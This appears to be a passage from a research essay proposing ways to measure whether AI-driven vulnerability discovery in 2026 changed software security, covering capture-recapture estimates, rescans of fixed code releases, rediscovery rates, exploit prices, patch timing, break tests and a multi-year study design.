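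Counts also depend on the tool, even when the flaws are already public. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) ran three scanners over the same collection of packaged software. Of the 80.7 million distinct findings, 66.8% came from only one scanner and 2.7% came from all three.

The table shows what each account implies for eight other measures. Supporters of the accounts have rarely made such specific predictions, so most entries are inferences from their reasoning.

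| Measure | Disrupted-stability | Never-stable | Gradual-change | Attacker-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New severe flaws per unit of search effort, in a fixed version | Jump with the models of 2026, then fall to a low level | High even with older models, and fall slowly | Rise by a modest step with each model | No prediction |
| Age of flaws when found | Rises sharply, then falls as old flaws run out | Same rise, but it lasts | Changes slowly | No prediction |
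| Share found before release | Rises until makers find nearly all | Stays low | Rises slowly | No prediction |
| Rediscovery rate | Jumps and stays high | Stays low, except for easy flaws | Rises slowly | No prediction |
| Exploit prices | Fall, then rise as good flaws become scarce | Same fall, but it lasts | Keep to the earlier trend | Same as never-stable |
| Time until half of installations are patched | Rises, then falls below the old level | Same rise, but it lasts | Keeps to the earlier trend | No prediction |
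| Exploited share of new flaws | Steady at first, then falls | Steady | Same as never-stable | Falls as disclosures rise |
| Losses per organisation | Rise, then fall back | Same rise, but it lasts | Keep to the earlier upward trend | Do not follow disclosures |

In five of the eight rows, the disrupted-stability and never-stable accounts predict the same thing for the first few years and differ only later, on whether the surge ends. Even good data from 2026 on patching, prices or losses therefore cannot distinguish them. Searches of an unchanged version of the software, the share of vulnerabilities found before release, and the rediscovery rate could distinguish them earlier.

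### Searching the same code again

Researchers can adjust for effort by searching the same unchanged release of a program every few months with the same budget. Because the code stays the same, every flaw in it was there from the start. Researchers would then count the newly found, confirmed severe flaws per $1,000 of computing.

The researchers should also give older models the same budget. If a model from early 2026 finds nearly as many flaws as the newest one, the main change was how much people searched, which favours the never-stable account. If it finds hardly any, improvements in the models made a difference.

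A scan that finds nothing may have failed. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) documents ways scanning tools lose results. One tool, deepsec, treats a finding as a duplicate if its type and title match an earlier one. When a change to the program brings back a bug marked as fixed, deepsec doesn't count it and still reports a successful scan. Another tool, OpenAnt, has an optional limit that makes it analyse only the code it ranks highest and skip the rest without notice. Researchers therefore need a log of the code each scan examined.

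They can also plant flaws, a technique that *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes. If a scan finds 40 of 50 planted flaws, it probably finds about 80% of similar real ones. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones, so the technique is more useful for noticing that a scan has got worse than for estimating how many flaws remain.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* argues that how many flaws remain is not a well-formed question, because whether something is a vulnerability depends on what the owner wants the software to do. A DNS server that answers queries from anybody is working properly if the owner meant it to be public, and is a security problem if not. Effort-adjusted discovery largely avoids this objection because it counts only what a stated method finds under stated rules, though it does not give a total number of flaws.

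### Capture–recapture

Two independent scans of a program can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities it has. The share of the second scan's findings that the first scan also found is roughly the share of all the program's vulnerabilities that the first scan found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

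Suppose that scan A finds 300 flaws, scan B finds 400, and 240 of these are the same. Scan B found 240 of A's 300 flaws, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the flaws in the program, then its 400 are 80% of the total:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{300\times 400}{240}=500$$

The scans found 460 different flaws between them, which leaves about 40 that neither found. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1)-1$, corrects for small numbers and gives almost the same total here. Allowing for chance, about 20 to 60 flaws would remain unseen.

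*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the general assumption behind this calculation, that each member of the population is equally likely to be captured. Software flaws are not equally likely to be found. Suppose some are so obvious that both scans are certain to find them. These flaws increase the overlap without showing how well the scans find the others. Every row of the next table would produce exactly the results above, with 300 flaws found by A, 400 by B and 240 by both.

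| Flaws that both scans always find | Other flaws | True total | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 40 |
| 200 | 500 | 700 | 240 |
| 220 | 720 | 940 | 480 |
| 235 | 2,145 | 2,380 | 1,920 |

In the second row, scan A finds the 200 obvious flaws and a fifth of the 500 harder ones, while scan B finds the same 200 and two-fifths of the harder ones. By chance, both scans find 40 of the same harder flaws. The simple formula still gives 40 unseen flaws, but there are 240. In the last row, it misses almost 2,000.

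Language models seem to find some flaws every time and others only occasionally. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript programs. They compared the findings with those of a conventional code scanner made by their employer, Snyk. Of the 158 model findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that did not match appeared only once.

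Some of those 161 were false alarms, and repeating the runs did not reliably expose them. All 25 model runs on one program reported that an attacker could slip commands into a database query, but the flagged function only printed the query and never contacted a database. On another program, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed, and this one is probably real.

False alarms push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out the simplest case, in which one list is complete and correct. If only three-quarters of the other list is correct, the estimate is a third too high. The error is the same in the opening example if 100 of B's 400 findings are false and none of those match A's. A and B then have 300 real findings each and share 240, which gives a total of 375 instead of 500.

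Researchers also have to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture–recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete logs, in tests where the true number was known. With exact identifiers, the 95% intervals contained the true number in about 95% of the simulations. When records were matched by what the action did, this fell to 40% in one of two test environments, and nothing in the output revealed the problem. For software flaws, a sensible rule is to treat two reports as one flaw if a single repair fixes both.

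### Using different methods

Scans that resemble each other tend to miss the same flaws. A single model will, according to Cloudflare, tend to look at code "through the exact same lens". Theodoro's live experiment shows how much this can matter. With two logs of the same general type, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding evidence of a different type, the state in which the agents left the system, raised this to 269. (Technical faults had ruled out another 23 runs.)

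A good pair for software might be a language model and a fuzzer, or models from two companies together with human reviewers. In Snyk's tests, the models were good at recognising familiar kinds of attack, while the conventional scanner was better at listing every place where the same mistake recurred. But methods can also be too different. If a fuzzer finds only memory errors and a model finds only logic errors, their findings will barely overlap and the formula will give a total that is far too high. Researchers should therefore make a separate estimate for each class of flaw.

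With three or more scans, researchers can estimate how much each pair overlaps beyond chance. They still have to make an assumption about the flaws that no scan found, and they cannot test it with the data. Reporting several estimates of the total, each under a different assumption, is safer than reporting one.

Software engineers have used the method since at least 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 reviews of planned features, treating each inspector's list of defects as a capture. They did not know the true number of defects, so they could not check the estimates. In 2015 Dan Geer proposed a version for security, in which one team would look for flaws and leave them unfixed until a second team had searched. *Vulnerability Forecasting* warns that the result may have little value if the code is changing quickly. Theodoro also cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima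 that uses the method to estimate how complete a language model's security audit is.

No such estimate seems to exist for a browser or an operating system that AI has searched, though the Linux kernel comes close. If Mythos's 479 flaws and the roughly 1,000 from Arizona State were all real and came from the same code, an overlap of 400 would imply about 1,200 flaws in total, and an overlap of 240 would imply about 2,000. Publishing the overlap would take little effort and would help test Chauvin's estimate.

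### Age, release and rediscovery

Researchers work out a flaw's age at discovery from the history of the code, which has the dating problems described earlier. The average age also depends on where people search. If they move from old files to new ones, it falls even though the old flaws are still there. The useful comparison is between the age of the flaws and the age of the code that people searched.

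For closed-source products, outsiders can estimate a flaw's age only by counting the released versions that contain it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) did this for the first companies in Project Glasswing. Their disclosures of flaws present in many versions rose by about 80%, and their disclosures of all flaws by about 120%, relative to Chinese companies, which could not use Mythos Preview. So the extra discoveries included many long-lived flaws, but not an unusually high proportion of them.

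The share of severe flaws found before release is the best early sign of the permanent advantage Anthropic hopes for, but it can't be calculated from public records because a flaw that never reaches users gets no CVE. Software makers would have to publish, for each release, how many severe flaws they found beforehand and how many anyone found in the following year. A maker with 90 found before release and 10 after would score 90%. The score could be high only because nobody looked very hard after release, so it needs to come with a search of the released version at a known budget.

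Rediscovery rates have to account for how long a second discovery was possible. Suppose a project receives 200 private reports, keeps each flaw secret for 10 days on average, and gets 40 second reports in that time. The raw duplication rate is 20%, but the flaws were secret for a combined 2,000 days, so the rate is 2% a day. At that rate, a flaw that stayed secret for 30 days would have a 45% chance of rediscovery. Without this correction, projects that fix flaws faster would seem to have lower rediscovery rates.

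Searchers may also avoid code that others are searching. Mosk found that after the launch, outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the fall may continue a shift that began before the launch. If outsiders leave a heavily searched program, its rediscovery rate can drop even as its flaws become scarce, which would wrongly favour the never-stable account.

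### Prices, patches and victims

Exploit prices could show how scarce useful flaws are without a count of the flaws, but the prices mean little unless we also know how many exploits people buy.

| Price | Number bought | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Exploits have become cheaper to make, and attackers wanted more |
| Falls | Hardly changes | Exploits have become cheaper, but attackers already had enough |
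| Rises | Falls | Good flaws have become scarce |
| Rises | Rises | Demand has grown |

The second row shows the attacker-limited account's prediction. Sales are secret, but brokers publish some of the prices they offer. To compare years, researchers would have to follow the same product, such as an exploit that takes over a fully updated phone without the owner touching anything, because its price might rise while the price of a simpler exploit fell.

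Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, count a rise in both the price and number of zero-days as good news, reasoning that attackers need new flaws when defenders patch the old ones quickly. They cite the broker Crowdfense for rising prices. But growing demand, for instance from governments that buy spyware, could also raise both, and that would not mean defenders were succeeding.

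Measuring the time until half of installations are patched requires a fixed sample of machines and a daily record of which version each one runs. Software makers have such records for products that report back to them, and Internet scans can provide similar records for many servers. Machines that never update must stay in the sample, or patching will look faster than it is. The time until 90% are patched also matters, because attackers can keep exploiting the slowest tenth.

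Mosk could observe only the steps before installation. Relative to other companies, Glasswing companies took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. Both figures exclude flaws still waiting in private, and that backlog could be growing.

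Studies of the exploited share should observe every flaw for the same period, such as 90 days from publication, and report the number exploited alongside the share. Before the launch, 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws were exploited within a month. Mosk found that this share then fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese companies. The number of exploited flaws did not change compared with large non-Chinese companies. The share fell because the Glasswing companies disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. The attacker-limited account predicts this pattern, but exploited flaws are so rare that the data rule out only a doubling in their number.

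A short observation period can also miss attacks. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, many of them home routers and cameras, the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication. For the Glasswing companies' products, it came on the day of publication. A 90-day limit would miss most of the attacks on the Chinese products.

Losses should be measured per organisation, because total losses grow whenever more businesses go online. The best source would be insurance claims from the same group of companies over several years, broken down by how the intruder got in and by company size. Healey and Jain cite figures from the research firm Cyentia showing that since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses have become twice as likely. A lasting split between protected and unprotected organisations would widen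 that gap, and an average across all companies could hide the change.

### Healey and Jain's indicators

Healey and Jain propose the fullest set of indicators so far. They sort the signs that would show the whole system shifting in defenders' favour into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Attackers would have to change their methods more often, intruders would be caught sooner, software would have fewer severe flaws, and incidents would become rarer and cheaper. Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* quotes Healey's principles for the project, including that trends matter more than exact values and that researchers should start with data that companies already publish.

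By mid-2025, many indicators of threat and vulnerability had improved. Mandiant's figure for how long intruders stay undetected had dropped from over 400 days in 2011 to about 12 days. Among the programs Veracode scanned, the share without any of the main web application flaws had risen from 32% in 2020 to 52%. But the consequences had mostly got worse, with median losses per incident about 15 times higher than in 2008.

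That combination is hard to reconcile with any account in which harm simply follows the number of flaws. It fits the attacker-limited account better, though companies also came to depend far more on computers over those years, which raises the loss from the same break-in. The figures stop before the models of 2026, so they are a useful baseline.

The framework's weakness is that some of its indicators can be interpreted in opposite ways. Healey and Jain took the fall in time to exploit, from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023, as a sign that faster patching was forcing attackers to hurry. But a model that writes exploits in hours would produce the same fall while defenders were losing. Patching should speed up first if defenders are forcing attackers to hurry, but it need not speed up at all if attackers simply have better tools. Researchers should pair indicators like this one with a second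 measurement and decide how to interpret the pair before the data arrive.

### Testing for a break

The gradual-change account predicts that a measure will stay on its old trend after the models of 2026 arrive. A standard test fits this equation to monthly data:

$$\log y_t = a + b\,t + c\,S_t + d\,(t-T)\,S_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$S_t$ is 0 before month $T$ and 1 from then on, so $c$ measures a sudden jump and $d$ measures a change in the growth rate. The last term is ordinary scatter. If $c$ is 0.7, the measure roughly doubled at once. If $c$ and $d$ are both close to zero, the old trend continued. The logarithm matters because a count that grows by the same percentage every month curves upwards on an ordinary scale, and the steep part is easy to mistake for a break.

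The Chow test compares how well one trend line fits the whole period with how well separate lines fit the months before and after $T$. Its usual thresholds apply only if researchers choose $T$ in advance. If they test every month and report the strongest result, they will find "breaks" in pure noise far more often than the nominal 5% of the time, so searching for an unknown date requires stricter thresholds.

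Vulnerability data are also hard to interpret because unusual months come in runs. If 60% of one month's deviation from the trend carries over to the next, 24 months of data estimate the average level about as precisely as six independent months would. Yun and colleagues found that flaws in the OSS-Fuzz data, which end in 2024, arrived in bursts, and they had to divide the record into shorter periods because no single steady process described it. A series that kept changing before the new models came out may well change again near their release by coincidence.

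Even a clear break at a model's release would not prove that the model caused it. Anthropic's free computing and the publicity also led to more searching for flaws that spring, and companies may have disclosed flaws they already knew about. The starting date is also uncertain, because Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

Mosk's study addresses several of these problems with a comparison group. It follows 13 Glasswing companies and 267 Chinese ones from October 2025 to September 2026. Disclosures at the Glasswing companies rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies. Mosk found no effect when testing a launch date one year earlier, and the increase was still about 100% after allowing for the Glasswing companies' own long-term trend. Mosk also checked whether the rise came from old reports released all at once. The median time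 between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests new discoveries.

This is good evidence that something that happened to these companies in the spring of 2026 increased disclosures, but weaker evidence about how much of the rise came from the model. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, which could use other American models, the increase up to May was only about 40%. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, roughly tripled, and the companies' own staff accounted for only a third to two-fifths of the rise. Publicity and other AI tools probably produced much of the rest. The study measures disclosures, so it cannot show how many flaws are left.

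### A study that could decide

Testing all four accounts requires old code, repeated searches and data on victims. A university group with a large grant could carry out the following design.

The study would use six pairs of open-source programs that have all existed since at least 2006. One program in each pair, such as curl, has been searched intensively for vulnerabilities by AI in 2026. The other has had few AI searches but is similar in programming language, size and purpose. For very large programs, such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, researchers would study one component of up to 200,000 lines of code.

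Each version gets three separate searches, each with a $3,000 budget. One uses an open-weight model, another uses the best model available at the time, and the third uses a fuzzer and a conventional code scanner. The open-weight model is included because researchers can keep its files. Cloudflare notes that developers have already seen models withdrawn or superseded, so a study that depended on one company's service could lose its basis for comparison partway through.

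In January 2027, the researchers search the releases of 2006, 2011, 2016, 2021 and January 2026. They also try three older open-weight models on the January 2026 release, to see whether models improved smoothly or in a jump. Every six months until January 2029, they search the January 2026 release again, along with the newest one. Computing for the 504 searches would cost about $1.5 million, and expert checking would probably cost more.

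**Controls.** Researchers plant secret flaws in every version and log the code that each search covers. Reviewers confirm the findings, merge duplicates and rate severity without knowing which search produced them. The researchers repeat some searches because a single run can mislead. In Theodoro's first experiment, the method scored above its 90% pass mark with one set of random numbers, but just below it with 30 further sets. All participants report real flaws to the maintainers immediately.

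**Victims.** Twelve programs are too few for studying attacks. If attackers exploit 1% of flaws, they would exploit only about five of 500 new ones. The study therefore also needs insurers' records for about 10,000 companies since 2024, including what software each company ran. If 1% of these companies file a claim each year for an incident that began with a software flaw, about 100 would do so in a normal year, and a rise to 150 would be hard to explain by chance.

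The searches of old releases test the claim about the past directly, by using the same tools to check whether a program had about as many severe flaws in 2006 as in 2026. Modern models may have been trained on published reports of the older flaws, which would raise the count for the old releases. So if the 2006 releases still have far fewer flaws, the growth is real. If the counts are about the same, the result is less certain.

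| Account | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Disrupted-stability | Severe flaws per program grew several times over between the 2006 and 2026 releases, or new models in 2029 still find as many new flaws per $1,000 in the January 2026 release as in the first round |
| Never-stable | Every method finds few severe flaws in the neglected programs in the first round, or the newest releases in 2029 have less than a tenth as many as those of January 2026 |
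| Gradual-change | One model finds several times as many severe flaws per $1,000 as the model before it, while the other steps are small |
| Attacker-limited | Claims that began with a software flaw rise by half or more at companies whose software had the most new disclosures, but not at similar companies with other software |

A large but level stock from 2006 to 2026 would fit both the disrupted-stability account, as a balance, and the never-stable account, as twenty years of neglect. The two accounts would then differ only in their predictions of whether the stock falls by 2029.

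The test of the gradual-change account is incomplete because it relies on open-weight models, which trail the best commercial ones by some months and may have improved more smoothly. Anthropic and OpenAI could fill this gap by giving the researchers access to retired models. The comparison of old releases doesn't need this access and could produce results within the first year.
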